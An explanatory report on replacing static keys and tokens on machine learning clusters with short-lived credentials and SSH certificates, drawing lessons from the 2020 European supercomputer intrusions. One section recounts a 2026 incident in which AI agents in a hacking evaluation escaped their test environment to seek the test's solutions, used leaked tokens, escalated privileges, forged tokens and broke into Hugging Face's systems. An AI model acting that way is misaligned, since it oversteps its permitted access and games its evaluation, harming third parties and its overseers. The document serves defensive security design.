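# Short-lived credentials and certificate-based access for machine learning clusters

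## What credentials does a machine learning cluster use, and what is wrong with static ones?

A machine learning cluster is a group of networked computers that many people share to train and run models. To use it, a person or program must present a credential, such as a key, certificate or token, that proves who they are. Many clusters still rely on static credentials, which either expire after months or years or work until someone revokes or replaces them. A short-lived credential expires after minutes or hours, so a thief who copies one has little time to use it.

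Two arrangements make short-lived credentials practical. An SSH certificate lets a person log in for a limited time with a key that a central service has signed. Workload identity federation lets a running job exchange a signed statement about itself for temporary access to a service such as cloud storage. Both add infrastructure, and sometimes extra logins, to work that researchers would like to leave running unattended.

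### From laptop to storage bucket

A researcher who wants to fine-tune a language model (train an existing model further on her own data) needs processors in compute nodes that her laptop cannot reach directly. She first connects to a login node over SSH, the standard protocol for logging in to a remote computer and running commands on it. At Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, four login nodes can be reached from the internet, and the compute nodes are behind a firewall. Mila's *Logging in to the cluster* forbids training on the login nodes because everyone shares them. She instead submits a script to the scheduler, the software, such as Slurm or Kubernetes, that places jobs on the cluster's computers. The scheduler may start her job hours later, when she is asleep.

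The job then downloads a base model from a model hub (a site for sharing models, such as Hugging Face). While it trains, it sends measurements to an experiment-tracking service such as Weights & Biases. It periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the partly trained model, to a cloud storage bucket, and at the end it saves the finished weights there too.

A user needs an SSH key to log in. The job needs a hub token, a tracking key and either a cloud access key or a service account key file for the bucket. Nobody is at the keyboard to enter these credentials when the job uses them, so people tend to store them where the job can read them.

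A credential establishes only who is asking, which is called authentication. Authorization is the separate decision about what that person or program may do. At Mila, for example, a user may open an SSH session on a compute node only while she has a job running there, and the session ends when the job does. Without a job on the node, she can't log in even with a valid key.

### Keys, signatures and tokens

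An SSH key is a pair of keys. The private key stays on the researcher's laptop and produces signatures. The public key can only check those signatures, so she can share it with anyone. On the cluster that the Center for AI Safety runs for researchers, the public key goes into a file named `authorized_keys` in the user's home directory, according to the center's *Connect to the cluster*.

*On the Security of SSH Client Signatures* (Bäumer, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) describes what happens at login. The laptop and the server set up an encrypted connection, and both derive from it a session identifier that no other connection shares. The laptop signs that identifier together with the user name and a few other fields, and the server checks the signature against the public key on its list. The private key never crosses the network, and a recorded signature can't be reused later because the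 next connection has a different identifier.

A bearer token works for whoever holds it, with no further proof. A program that calls Hugging Face's hosted models sends the token itself with the request, so anyone who finds that token in a log file can do whatever it permits. According to Hugging Face's *User access tokens*, a token with the "write" role lets its holder change every repository its owner can change, while a fine-grained token can be limited to a single model.

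Cloud keys fall between the two. AWS's *Manage access keys for IAM users* describes an access key as an identifier and a secret, which a program uses together to sign its requests to Amazon's cloud. A Google service account, an account for a program rather than a person, has an RSA private key that people usually download as a file. Google Cloud's *Best practices for managing service account keys* explains that the program signs a short statement with this key and receives an access token in return. Signing protects the secret in transit, but not if someone copies it from the disk.

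How long a thief can keep access depends on the longest-lived credential they can copy. The access tokens that Google's command-line tool uses last 60 minutes by default, and up to 12 hours if an administrator extends them, according to Google Cloud. But when a person logs in, the tool also saves a refresh token, which lasts much longer and is used only to obtain new access tokens. A thief who copies both can keep obtaining new access tokens after the first one expires.

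Revocation invalidates a credential before it expires, and it can be fast. Anyone who finds a leaked Hugging Face token can submit it to a public address, and the token stops working at once. Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *SSH Keys* says that changes to a user's public keys often reach Canada's national research clusters within minutes but can take about 30 minutes. Users there can also paste a key by hand into a file on a single cluster, and someone has to remember to remove that copy too. Unlike expiry, revocation requires somebody to notice the theft.

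### Where the credentials sit

Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)* and Weights & Biases' *wandb login* describe where their tools keep or look for tokens, and the AWS and Google guides do the same for cloud keys.

| Credential | Usual location | Who can read it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSH private key | `~/.ssh/` on the laptop | Any program running as the user; a passphrase, if she set one, keeps the contents encrypted | Someone removes the public key from the servers |
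| AWS access key | Shared credentials file, or environment variables | Any program running as the user, including her jobs | Someone deactivates or deletes it |
| Google service account key | Downloaded JSON file, often with a second copy in the command-line tool's settings | Anyone who can open either copy | Someone disables or deletes it, unless its creator set an expiry time |
| Model hub token | `~/.cache/huggingface/token`, or the `HF_TOKEN` variable | Any program running as the user, including her jobs | For a pasted token, the owner deletes or refreshes it; a browser login gives one that expires but renews itself while in use |
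| Experiment-tracking key | `~/.netrc`, a settings file, or the `WANDB_API_KEY` variable | Any program running as the user, including her jobs | Someone replaces or deletes it |

Cluster administrators, and any intruder who gains administrator rights, can generally read every file on the cluster. Apart from the SSH key, the credentials in the table are often stored in the researcher's home directory on the cluster, so a thief who has her SSH key can reach them too. Google Cloud describes a similar attack on its virtual machines, in which a thief logs in with a stolen SSH key and then requests the token for the machine's service account from the machine's internal metadata service.

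Environment variables, the named values that a shell passes to the programs it starts, spread keys further. According to SchedMD, which develops Slurm, a submitted job receives the user's whole environment by default. A researcher who sets a cloud key in her shell therefore sends it with every job she submits from that shell, even jobs that don't use the cloud, unless she knows about the option to turn this off and uses it.

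Clusters that use Kubernetes can store such data in a dedicated object, the Secret. Kubernetes stores Secrets unencrypted unless an administrator configures encryption, and the base64 encoding it uses for their values offers no confidentiality. Any user who can launch a job that uses a Secret can also read its value, even if the cluster's rules bar that user from reading it directly. If a team puts a cloud key in a Secret so that all its members' jobs can write to one bucket, each member can obtain the key.

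### What is wrong with static SSH keys

In *Enabling Secure Shell Access with OpenID Connect*, Gudu, Hardt and colleagues (2025) set out the standard complaints about static credentials. They work at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and built a replacement, so they have an interest in making these complaints, but administrators elsewhere describe the same problems.

An SSH key isn't tied to a person. If a doctoral student gives a colleague her private key so that he can restart her jobs, the server can't distinguish his logins from hers and records both under her account. Any later investigation into what he did would start with the wrong person.

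The key also does not expire. It stays valid until an administrator removes it, even after its owner has left or a thief has copied it. Clusters can deal with people who leave by putting an end date on the account. Mila, for example, grants access for the length of a person's stay. An end date does little, however, about a key stolen in the first month of a four-year doctorate.

A passphrase would help protect the private key by encrypting it on disk, but the server's administrator cannot require one. Davenport, who led the University of Bath's response to the 2020 intrusions at European supercomputers, points out in *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* (2026) that the standard key-making program accepts an empty passphrase and does not check a passphrase's strength. The administrator holds only the public key and cannot tell from it how the user protects the private key or which machines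 it is stored on.

The last complaint concerns the server's key. On the first connection, the SSH program shows a fingerprint of the server's public key and asks whether to trust it, an approach called trust on first use. Mila publishes the correct fingerprints and tells users to reject any other, but the check depends on a new user comparing a string of 43 random-looking characters. If she types "yes" without comparing them, an attacker between her and the cluster can pose as the login node.

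Davenport also points out that SSH keeps, next to the key, a list of every server the user has connected to, and often a settings file giving the user name, key and route for each one. An intruder can use these files to find other servers where the key may work, and researchers who use large machines tend to have accounts on several.

Even a strong passphrase doesn't protect a key from misuse through agent forwarding, which some users turn on to get from a login node to a compute node. The SSH agent, a program on the user's laptop, holds the unlocked key and signs requests that the login node passes back to it. Bäumer and colleagues warn that the agent will sign arbitrary messages, so whoever controls the login node can sign as the user while she is connected. They found two SSH programs that switch forwarding on by default. Users can avoid the risk by tunnelling through the login node, so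 that the laptop signs for the second connection itself.

The keys themselves are mostly sound mathematically. Bäumer and colleagues collected 31.6 million public keys from code-hosting sites in two scans, and in January 2025 they found fewer than 400 that were broken or weak in the ways they tested. They also found a serious fault in the Windows program PuTTY that let them recover a certain type of private key from about 60 signatures, which its maintainer has since fixed. Stronger keys would therefore help little, because the problem is how people store keys and how long they keep them. A second factor helps where a cluster requires one. Mila's *Get Started with the Cluster* has new users enrol an app that generates one-time codes, so a stolen key may not be enough there.

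### The same faults in cloud keys and tokens

Cloud keys are just as easy to share. Google Cloud warns that when one colleague creates a service account key for another, copies tend to remain in mailboxes and chat histories. The cloud's logs then record the service account, so they do not show who used the key. The keys do not expire by default, and because programs use them unattended, nobody types a passphrase or a one-time code. A thief who steals one therefore avoids the two-step verification that may protect a password. AWS notes that its shared credentials file holds keys in plain text. Only trust on first use has no real counterpart, because cloud services identify themselves with ordinary web certificates.

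AWS says that exposed long-term credentials remain the most common way attackers get in among the incidents its response team sees. It gives no figures, and its team sees only some incidents, but the claim fits research on exposed keys. *Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) searched about ten million websites for the keys of 14 services and tested each candidate against the service concerned. It found 1,748 that still worked, including 283 for AWS and 181 for OpenAI. The working keys had been public for 12 months on average, and about half disappeared within two weeks after the researchers notified their owners. The study covered public websites, not clusters, so it doesn't measure how often training jobs leak keys, but it shows that a static key can stay public and usable for months if nothing makes it expire.

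Machine learning code can leak credentials in several ways. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026) reports that about 14% of the AI applications on Hugging Face use secrets such as keys and tokens. The most common leaks were of RSA private keys (662), Alibaba cloud keys (145) and Hugging Face's own keys (125), even though Hugging Face scans for exposed secrets. Logging can also expose keys. Mila's sample training script copies only environment variables whose names begin with "SLURM" into the record it sends to the tracking service, and a researcher who removed that filter would upload her keys as well. Coding agents are a newer risk. Allam (2026), whose company sells an alternative to static keys, notes in *How OIDC workload identity works* that an agent that prints the environment to find a bug sends any key in it to the model's provider and into the session logs.

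### Why people like them anyway

Static keys are convenient. Davenport recalls that researchers adopted SSH keys because typing a password for every file copy and remote job was tedious. A key also lets `scp`, `rsync`, `git` and any script that calls them log in without a person present. At Mila, one entry in a settings file works for every program that reads the file. Mila's *Track Experiments with Weights & Biases (WandB)* explains that a user also logs in to the tracking service only once per cluster, and later jobs read the key from her home directory until someone replaces it.

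Static credentials also depend on few other services. A server that checks an SSH key against a file on its own disk does not need an identity provider, the service that signs people in and confirms their identity to other systems. If the identity provider goes down, a researcher with a key can still log in and rescue a failing run. Some clusters give their compute nodes no internet access, so jobs there cannot fetch new tokens from outside. Jobs can also be long: Bath let them run for up to a week, not counting time in the queue. A static key set at submission will still work when the job saves its last checkpoint.

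Google Cloud urges customers to avoid service account keys wherever they can. For production systems that must use them, it advises against setting an expiry time, since an expired key could cause an outage, and recommends replacing the keys on a schedule instead. AWS concedes that some organizations cannot give up long-term keys straight away. Gudu and colleagues worked with supercomputer administrators and security experts to set the requirements for their replacement for static keys. Two of these requirements preserve what people like about static keys: `scp`, `rsync` and `git` must keep working, and users should not have to change their habits much.

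## What have thefts of cluster credentials shown?

Two intrusions show in detail how thieves use credentials taken from research and AI clusters. In May 2020 intruders moved between European supercomputers with stolen SSH credentials, and several sites cancelled every user's key. In July 2026 AI agents running on OpenAI's models collected cloud keys, cluster tokens and a key to the private network inside Hugging Face. Static credentials helped the intruders both times, but some of the credentials used in 2026 were short-lived, and the agents got around their expiry by requesting or forging new ones.

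### European supercomputers, May 2020

On 11 May 2020, the operators of ARCHER, then the UK's main academic supercomputer, at the University of Edinburgh, switched off logins because of a "security exploitation" on the login nodes, according to SecurityWeek's *Cyberattack Hits ARCHER Supercomputer in UK* (2020). Running and queued jobs continued, but users could not submit new ones. In a later update quoted by Bitdefender, the operators described a major issue across the academic community that affected several computers in the UK and elsewhere in Europe.

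The security team of EGI, a federation of research computing centres, wrote that the attacker was "hopping from one victim to another using compromised SSH credentials". Infosecurity Magazine, which quoted the team, listed affected sites in Switzerland, Germany and Spain as well as Edinburgh. The attackers logged in from three networks they had already compromised, one in Poland and two in China. EGI's phrase "SSH credentials" covers both passwords and keys, so it doesn't show how many of the stolen credentials were keys.

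Researchers' habits made it easy for intruders to move from one machine to another. Davenport explains that users start on a university machine and work up to regional and national ones, so an intruder with one account could look for the next target in the list of servers that SSH keeps.

Davenport's timeline from the University of Bath follows one of these hops. Bath's cluster, Balena, had 400 users. A warning about ARCHER reached the cluster's manager at 23:23 on 11 May, and he forwarded it to the system administrator. By the next afternoon, the university's security manager had found one account with onward access to Balena. That evening, the administrator saw no sign that the intruders had gained root access, and Davenport approved a temporary stop on outgoing connections. By 23:01, the team was preparing to report that intruders had reached both Balena and a general Linux service. On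 13 May, the administrator came to believe that the intruders had compromised Balena, and the team took it offline from that afternoon until 22 May.

The team later treated 3 to 15 May as the period of the attack, so the intruders may have had access for eight days before the first warning. News also travelled slowly between sites, and a static key keeps working through all such delays. The Jülich supercomputing centre told the German branch of Cray, ARCHER's supplier, about the danger. That branch told Cray's UK branch, which told ARCHER's operators. Bath's emails about the incident went into spam folders.

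Late on 13 May, staff at Isambard, a regional supercomputer, suggested disabling all SSH keys because the attack was probably spreading through them. Davenport noted that this would cause users significant friction. The next morning he was still asking whether to cancel every key and password or only those on Balena. He does not record a removal of all keys. Bath made everyone who had used Balena during the attack period change their university password, because the team could not rule out that the intruders had installed a program to capture passwords, though there was no evidence of one. Davenport decided against a reset for all 25,000 users of the university's systems, with online exams due to start the following Monday.

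Other sites accepted the inconvenience of replacing credentials. ARCHER's operators invalidated all existing passwords and SSH keys. Isambard's staff found no evidence of a break-in but followed ARCHER's advice and brought part of the machine back with scrambled passwords and forced key changes, according to HPC-UK's *HPC RSE Meeting Notes* (2020).

The Flemish university centres, which share accounts through the VSC, had also found nothing abnormal. VSC's *Security measures 20 May 2020* (2020) nevertheless gave users a week's notice that the centres would remove every public key uploaded before that date. Running jobs would continue, but users could not log in again until they had uploaded a new key, which could take up to an hour to start working. Any key already stolen would also have worked during that week. The centres reduced this risk by blocking most logins from outside university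 networks and Belgian internet providers from the first afternoon.

Accounts of the motive conflict. EGI's security team described the aim as mining cryptocurrency, and EGI (2020) said on 20 May that malicious actors had put mining software on some of the machines. A University of Edinburgh spokesman called reports of mining at ARCHER incorrect, according to The Block's *Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners* (2020). Davenport and others at Bath were also unconvinced, and thought the mining might be camouflage. The motive affects how much short-lived credentials would have helped. A miner wants processor time for as long as possible and loses most of the profit if access ends after a few hours, but a thief who wants data may need only one login.

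The intruders also gained root on at least one machine. A regional centre told Bath that the intruders had used a hidden program to open a root shell and had left another program, probably for altering log files. Infosecurity Magazine mentions a claim that they used a Linux flaw catalogued in 2019, but Davenport wrote in 2026 that people without access to classified information still didn't know what the exploit was.

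Expiring SSH credentials would probably have slowed these intruders without stopping them. This is an inference, since nobody has published a full account of when the intruders stole and used each credential. A credential that expired after 12 hours would have been useless for reaching another machine several days later. But an intruder with root on a login node can wait for the next researcher to log in and use her forwarded SSH agent to sign in elsewhere while she is connected.

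### The intrusion into Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, during an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability, AI agents (models that carry out long series of commands on their own) left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems to look for the test's solutions.

Hugging Face and OpenAI have both published unusually detailed accounts. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, before the company knew whose agents were responsible. Its *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) followed on 27 July with a fuller timeline. The summary of that report, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), describes about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July. OpenAI also published a technical report with a timeline.

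#### Tokens that anyone could find

Users had publicly exposed the first Hugging Face credentials the agents used, so the agents did not have to steal them. OpenAI traces the use of exposed tokens to 13 May, when an agent in a training run used a user's token to search for a missing file. On 26 May, other agents found six exposed tokens and used them to try to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI has found no evidence that these uses were connected to the July intrusion.

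On 10 July an agent found 14 working tokens in a public dataset on Hugging Face's site. It checked that the tokens' accounts had write access, then posted the tokens on an improvised message board where other agents could get them. Over the next three days, agents used exposed user credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's software to get further into the company's systems.

The agents also used exposed logins for other services. A public archive of pasted text contained a login for a storage service that OpenAI does not name. From 9 to 13 July, the agents used that account to store attack files and more stolen credentials. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026), citing an OpenAI update, counts four exposed accounts at four services. Delinea sells credential management tools, so it has an interest in the lessons it draws, but it takes most of its facts from Hugging Face's timeline.

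The incident shows that an agent can find and test leaked tokens as a routine step, but small numbers from one incident can't establish how common such tokens are. The findings also fit the web survey by Demir and colleagues, in which working keys had been public for a year on average. Nobody has reported how long the 14 tokens had been exposed. If they had been set to expire after an hour, they would probably have stopped working before the agent found them. The agents might still have got into Hugging Face, because any account that could upload a dataset would have been enough.

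#### One credential for many jobs

Inside OpenAI, many research workloads used the same credential to fetch software packages from an internal store called Artifactory. The agents were supposed to have this credential, so they did not need to break in to use it for writing notes to each other in the store.

On 26 June agents combined the shared credential with a flaw in the store's token renewal and obtained an administrator token at 20:15 UTC. By 20:37 they had used it to create two administrator accounts of their own, which would have remained even if the token had expired after an hour.

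A monitoring tool flagged unusual scanning on 27 June. Responders traced it to the evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. On 5 July, after the agents' heavy use had made the store unavailable, responders found an unauthorized account and signs of an administrator-level break-in. OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials that day and, by 6 July, had removed the shared credential from new workloads. Nine days had passed since the agents first gained administrator access.

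A shorter lifetime for the shared credential would probably have made no difference, because the workloads were entitled to it and any system that renewed it would have given the agents a fresh copy. Giving each workload its own credential, with permission only to download packages, would have helped more. OpenAI could then have seen which workload was misusing the store and cut it off without interrupting the rest.

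#### Cloud keys and cluster tokens

At 04:38 UTC on 11 July, a malicious dataset caused a Hugging Face worker, a program that processes users' datasets, to return its environment variables. The variables contained AWS keys and a static password for an internal database, according to Delinea. Within half an hour, credentials for Hugging Face and its cloud account were on the agents' message board.

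The agents logged in to the database with the static password at 19:59, about 15 hours after that first disclosure. They read from it, but Hugging Face found no sign that they changed anything or copied data in bulk. A password that lasted an hour would have expired by then. That would have delayed the agents but might not have kept them out of the database, because by 19:53 they had root on the machine where a worker ran and could probably have read a fresh password there.

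Other credentials in the chain already expired automatically. The agents obtained temporary cloud credentials from the metadata service of the machine running the worker. They used these to authenticate to the Kubernetes cluster as that machine, then requested tokens belonging to more privileged services. The cluster issued tokens valid for 24 hours. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026) points out that the agents requested these tokens through a documented interface, as the cluster's rules allowed, rather than stealing them.

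The agents spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems, so a single 24-hour token covered a large part of the intrusion. With one-hour tokens, they would have had to request new ones more often, which software can easily do. The tokens' permissions contributed more to the damage than their lifetime did. One token belonged to a storage service that could start programs anywhere in the cluster, and the agents used that token to start a program with full access to the underlying machine.

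#### The Tailscale key and the other 135

With root access on a machine and tokens for more privileged services, the agents read a single stored object that held 136 keys. Delinea quotes Hugging Face on this step: "Everything that follows, on this day and the next, descends from it."

One of the keys was an auth key for Tailscale, whose software links a company's machines in a private network. An auth key lets a new machine join. This key was long-lived and reusable, and Hugging Face had meant it for machines that run automated software tests. OpenAI's timeline puts its extraction at 20:18 UTC on 11 July, and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* puts its first use at 21:23. The agents enrolled 181 machines over the whole campaign. Shortly before 23:00 on 12 July, they enrolled an outside machine that they controlled, and within two hours they had used the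 network to download Hugging Face's private source code.

Tailscale says the agents exploited no flaw in its software but concedes that it should have been able to prevent the intrusion. It argues that the long-lived key did not need to exist, and that workload identity federation could have reduced the risk. Tailscale sells some of the alternatives it recommends, but its argument is sound on this point. If test machines had proved their identity each time they joined, the store would have held no auth key for the agents to read.

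Expiry alone would have achieved less. If Hugging Face had put a new one-hour key into the same store every hour, agents with access to the store could have read each new key. Machines that were already enrolled would also have stayed enrolled, because each uses its own key. A one-time key would have limited the agents to one enrolment per theft.

Another of the 136 keys belonged to an internal service that connected to Hugging Face's clusters. The company had used the same key on many clusters and given it full administrator rights. At 22:43 UTC the agents used it to gain administrator control of two clusters within one second. A program that fast can use a stolen credential before any practical lifetime runs out. Expiry could have helped only if the key had expired in the hour or two between the theft and the first use.

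On 12 July the agents took more credentials from workers in four cloud regions. These included database logins, a cloud service account key, tokens for the company's messaging platform and dozens of keys for outside services.

#### Stolen signing keys

The credentials from the cluster's secret store included a key that Hugging Face used to sign identity tokens. A stolen token works only until it expires, but with the signing key, the agents could make a new token whenever they needed one, for any user or service whose tokens that key could sign. According to trackr.live, the issuer also has no record of such tokens, because it never issued them.

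By 09:50 UTC on 12 July, a forged token worked on Hugging Face's internal storage service. Delinea writes that Hugging Face observed the agents using such tokens to read only their own private datasets, but OpenAI says an agent used one to download a private 731-megabyte file from a user's account.

On 13 July, agents inside OpenAI stole the signing key of the internal package store and forged an administrator token. Six days later, agents running on a different OpenAI model found the stolen key material in a part of the store that anyone there could read, and forged a new administrator token that the store accepted. Limiting each forged token to five minutes would not have hindered the agents, but replacing the signing key between the two incidents would have stopped the second group from using it.

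Replacing a stolen signing key doesn't always stop forged tokens at once, because services often keep a local copy of the matching public key and accept the tokens until they refresh that copy or the tokens expire. trackr.live recommends keeping the signing key in a system that signs on request and never releases the key. An intruder who can ask that system to sign anything could still forge tokens, so trackr.live also recommends that a separate service first check who each token is for, where it will be used and how long it will last. The same danger applies to an SSH certificate authority, which also depends on a signing key.

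#### Detection and revocation

Hugging Face's monitoring detected signs of the intrusion and connected them, but rated the alert too low to page the on-call team. The last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after the security team cut off network access, according to noze. Hugging Face then revoked and replaced the affected credentials and began a wider replacement as a precaution, but it did not give dates for individual keys. It also advised users to replace their access tokens.

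The wider replacement covered clusters that the agents had never accessed. Hugging Face also moved workloads to workload identity where it had not yet done so. Delinea argues that when credentials are static and shared, a company cannot prove what a thief did not reach, so it has to replace them all. The events of 2020 support this argument, since Isambard and the Flemish centres changed their users' keys without any evidence of a break-in.

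OpenAI noticed later, when it received an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July about unusual activity in its own systems. At 14:43, while responders were still investigating, agents used stolen cloud credentials to read 956 secrets from OpenAI's secrets management service. Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company. They warned Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials.

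### Would expiry have stopped the intruders?

The last column of the table is inferred. It assumes that SSH logins last 12 hours and that credentials for programs last one hour and renew automatically for as long as the legitimate user needs them.

| Credential | Actual lifetime | Time from theft or exposure to use | Likely effect of expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSH keys or passwords, European supercomputers | Keys: until someone removed them | Unknown; the attack on Bath may have begun eight days before the first warning | Slowed: old copies would have failed, but an intruder with root on a login node could have used new logins |
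| Hugging Face user tokens found in public | Unknown; still valid when found | Unknown | Probably stopped the use of these tokens |
| Shared package store credential, OpenAI | Unknown | None; the agents' workloads received it by design | Not affected |
| Database password, Hugging Face | Static | About 15 hours | Slowed: the agents could probably have read a new one |
| Cluster service tokens, Hugging Face | 24 hours | Not applicable; the agents requested them | Not affected: they could request more |
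| Tailscale auth key | Long-lived and reusable | About one hour, then repeated use into the next day | Slowed: stopped only if no new key went into the same store |
| Shared administrator credential for clusters, Hugging Face | Unknown | One to two hours | Slowed |
| Signing keys, Hugging Face and OpenAI | Until someone replaced them | Up to six days at OpenAI | Not affected by token expiry |

Expiry protects best against the use of old credentials, such as tokens in a public dataset or a key copied from another university weeks earlier. It does little to stop an intruder who still controls the machine that receives new credentials.

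Limits on permissions and network access worked better against the agents. Delinea reports that the cluster machines' cloud permissions blocked every attempt to change cloud resources, although the agents had marked the destructive calls as trial runs. Access rules also blocked 84 operations against the credential store and cluster keys. The main production database accepted connections only from approved addresses, and the agents never reached it. OpenAI describes a separate agent that obtained a machine's temporary credentials but could use them only to read details of that machine and its own program. The cluster denied its requests for stored secrets.

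Hugging Face did not apply such limits everywhere. The agents connected from two outside hosting companies using temporary credentials issued to one of its cloud machines, and the cloud accepted them. Hugging Face has since committed to stricter checks on where requests come from, which could make a stolen credential useless outside the company's network even before it expires.

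## How does an SSH certificate replace a static SSH key?

An SSH certificate contains a user's public key, a list of permitted accounts and an expiry time, all signed by a certificate authority (CA). A server that trusts the CA can check the certificate at login even if it has never seen the key. A researcher still logs in by signing with a private key on her laptop, but nobody has to register her public key on the server or remember to remove it when she leaves.

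The SSH certificate format is older than most machine learning clusters. OpenSSH (2010), the project that develops the most widely used SSH software, introduced it in version 5.4. Its developers reused SSH's own encodings and signatures because they were uncomfortable with the complexity of X.509, the certificate format that websites use. *SSH Certificate Format* (Miller, 2026), a draft internet standard, lists nine programs and libraries that support SSH certificates. PuTTY, which many Windows users have, added support in 2022. Most researchers therefore already have an SSH program that can use a certificate, although they usually need another program to obtain one.

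### From sign-in to login

The Karlsruhe group whose complaints about static keys appear above built a set of tools called oinit to issue certificates. Hardt, Gudu and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SSH with OpenId Connect*, show it in use. After a one-time setup, a researcher types her usual `ssh` command, and the following happens before the connection opens:

1. The oinit program finds the server on its list and asks which identity provider she wants to use.
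2. A helper program, oidc-agent, obtains an access token from that provider. She signs in through a browser if the helper has no valid login saved.
3. Her laptop makes a new key pair.
4. The laptop sends the token and the new public key to the CA. The private key stays on the laptop.
5. The CA checks the token with the identity provider, looks up whether she may use this server and under which account name, and signs a certificate containing that name.
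6. The laptop stores the private key and certificate in its SSH agent, and later logins reuse them until the certificate expires.

The new key pair in step 3 matters because a certificate is not secret, since the laptop shows it to every server. If the CA kept signing the same public key, a thief who had once copied the private key could log in with any newer certificate they obtained. With a new pair each time, a stolen key is useless once its certificate expires.

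The laptop still keeps one longer-lived credential, the helper program's refresh token, encrypted with a passphrase. Gudu and colleagues report that such tokens last between 24 hours and a year, depending on the provider. A thief who copied the refresh token and learned the passphrase could request new certificates until the token expired.

Some researchers work on machines that have no browser. GÉANT, which runs shared network and sign-in services for European research, has them sign in on a second device. The terminal shows a link or a QR code, which the researcher opens on her phone to sign in with two factors. The waiting login program then receives an access token and exchanges it for a certificate. A known weakness of this design is that an attacker can start a login himself, send the researcher the link and hope she approves it.

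To log in, the laptop sends the account name, the certificate instead of the plain public key, and a signature made with the private key. The server verifies the CA's signature on the certificate and checks that the CA issued it for a user, not a server, that the current time is within its validity period, and that one of its listed names may use the requested account. The server also applies any restrictions in the certificate and must refuse the login if it doesn't support one of them. Finally, it verifies the laptop's signature using the public key in the certificate, so someone who copies the certificate can't log in without the private key.

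The server needs no connection to the CA or the identity provider for any of this. If either goes down, researchers who already hold certificates can keep logging in until their certificates expire. The server checks the time only at login, so an open session continues after the certificate expires.

### One certificate, field by field

Miller's draft prints several sample certificates, byte by byte. One of them, 519 bytes long, contains these fields:

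| Field | Value in the sample | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Key type | `ssh-ed25519-cert` | Gives the algorithm of the user's key |
| Nonce | 32 random bytes | Makes it harder to craft two certificates that share one signature |
| Public key | 32 bytes | Checks the user's signature at login |
| Serial number | 123456789 | Identifies the certificate in logs and revocation lists |
| Role | User | Stops anyone from using the certificate to identify a server |
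| Identifier, or key ID | `gregor` | Gives a readable name for the server's log |
| Principals | `gregor`, `gregorsamsa` | List the accounts or names the certificate is good for |
| Validity | Start of 2020 to end of 2050 | Sets when the certificate begins and stops working |
| Critical options | `force-command` = `/bin/true`; `source-address` = `127.0.0.0/8,::1` | Restrict what the user can run and where she can connect from |
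| Extensions | Five permissions, including agent forwarding and a terminal | Allow optional SSH features |
| Signature key | The CA's public key | Shows which CA signed |
| Signature | Made with the CA's private key | Covers everything above |

This sample certificate would be of little use on a cluster, because its holder could connect only from the server itself and run only a program that does nothing. It is also valid for 31 years. The format permits any lifetime, and a special value in the expiry field means the certificate never expires, so a certificate is short-lived only if the CA gives it a short lifetime.

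Critical options and extensions have the same layout, but a server must refuse a certificate with a critical option it doesn't recognise. Otherwise, an old server would ignore a restriction that the CA had imposed. The server ignores extensions it doesn't recognise, because the user then only lacks an optional feature.

An administrator can use these fields to fix some of the problems with static keys. If the CA omits the extension for agent forwarding, the server must not allow forwarding in that session, but OpenSSH's signing tool includes the extension by default, so the administrator has to turn it off. A source address could limit a certificate to a university's network. This would block a thief elsewhere, but also a researcher at a conference who has not connected to the university's VPN.

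For unattended work, a certificate can include a forced command that starts only the file-transfer program, so a script can copy results without getting a full shell. The forced command restricts only what runs on the server, so the CA must also leave out the forwarding extensions to stop the holder from tunneling other connections through the server.

Oinit uses a forced command so that researchers can log in to a cluster without knowing their account name there. Gudu and colleagues show a certificate whose principals are `diana`, a personal account, and `oinit`, a shared account. The researcher logs in as `oinit`, and the forced command switches her to the account that the CA wrote into the certificate. The shared account can run nothing else.

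An administrator can also sign certificates by hand with `ssh-keygen`, the program that makes ordinary SSH keys. The manual in FreeBSD, an operating system that includes OpenSSH, gives the options. This command would give a user called Alice a 12-hour certificate for one account, usable only from one range of addresses:

```
ssh-keygen -s user_ca -I alice@example.org -z 1001 \
  -n alice -V +12h -O source-address=192.0.2.0/24 id_ed25519.pub
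```

Here `-s` gives the CA's private key, `-I` the key ID, `-z` the serial number, `-n` the principals and `-V` the validity period. `ssh-keygen -L -f id_ed25519-cert.pub` prints the certificate's fields. Signing by hand is enough to try certificates out, but a cluster that issues them every day needs a service to sign them.

### One setting on each server

Each server needs a copy of the CA's public key and one line in its SSH configuration:

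```
TrustedUserCAKeys /etc/ssh/user_ca.pub
```

On a cluster with 400 users, static keys require at least 400 entries that every login node can read, and someone must change an entry whenever a user replaces a laptop or loses a key. The line above stays the same when users join or leave. The certificate contains the user's public key, and the CA's signature replaces the entry that an administrator or user would otherwise have made. Each user still needs an account on the cluster, and closing that account still ends the user's access.

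By default, the account name must match one of the certificate's principals. The `AuthorizedPrincipalsFile` setting instead points to a file that lists the principals allowed into each account. Three researchers who share an account can then use their own certificates, and the key ID in the log shows which of them logged in. GÉANT uses a similar mapping between organisations. Its CA writes a person's federation-wide identifier into the certificate, and each computing centre maps that identifier to a local account, so one certificate can work at centres where the person has different user names.

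A server that trusts a CA still accepts every key in users' `authorized_keys` files, including any that a thief has copied, unless the administrator also sets `AuthorizedKeysFile none`. An intruder who gets in once with a certificate could also add their own key to such a file and return after the certificate has expired. A cluster may need to accept both certificates and static keys during a changeover, but it gets the full benefit of expiry only when it stops accepting static keys.

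### How users recognise the real server

The CA can also sign the servers' keys. A host certificate has the same fields as a user certificate, but its role is "host" and its principals are the server's names or addresses. The server presents the certificate while setting up the encrypted connection, and signs with the matching private key. The client checks the CA's signature and refuses the certificate if the name the user typed isn't among the principals.

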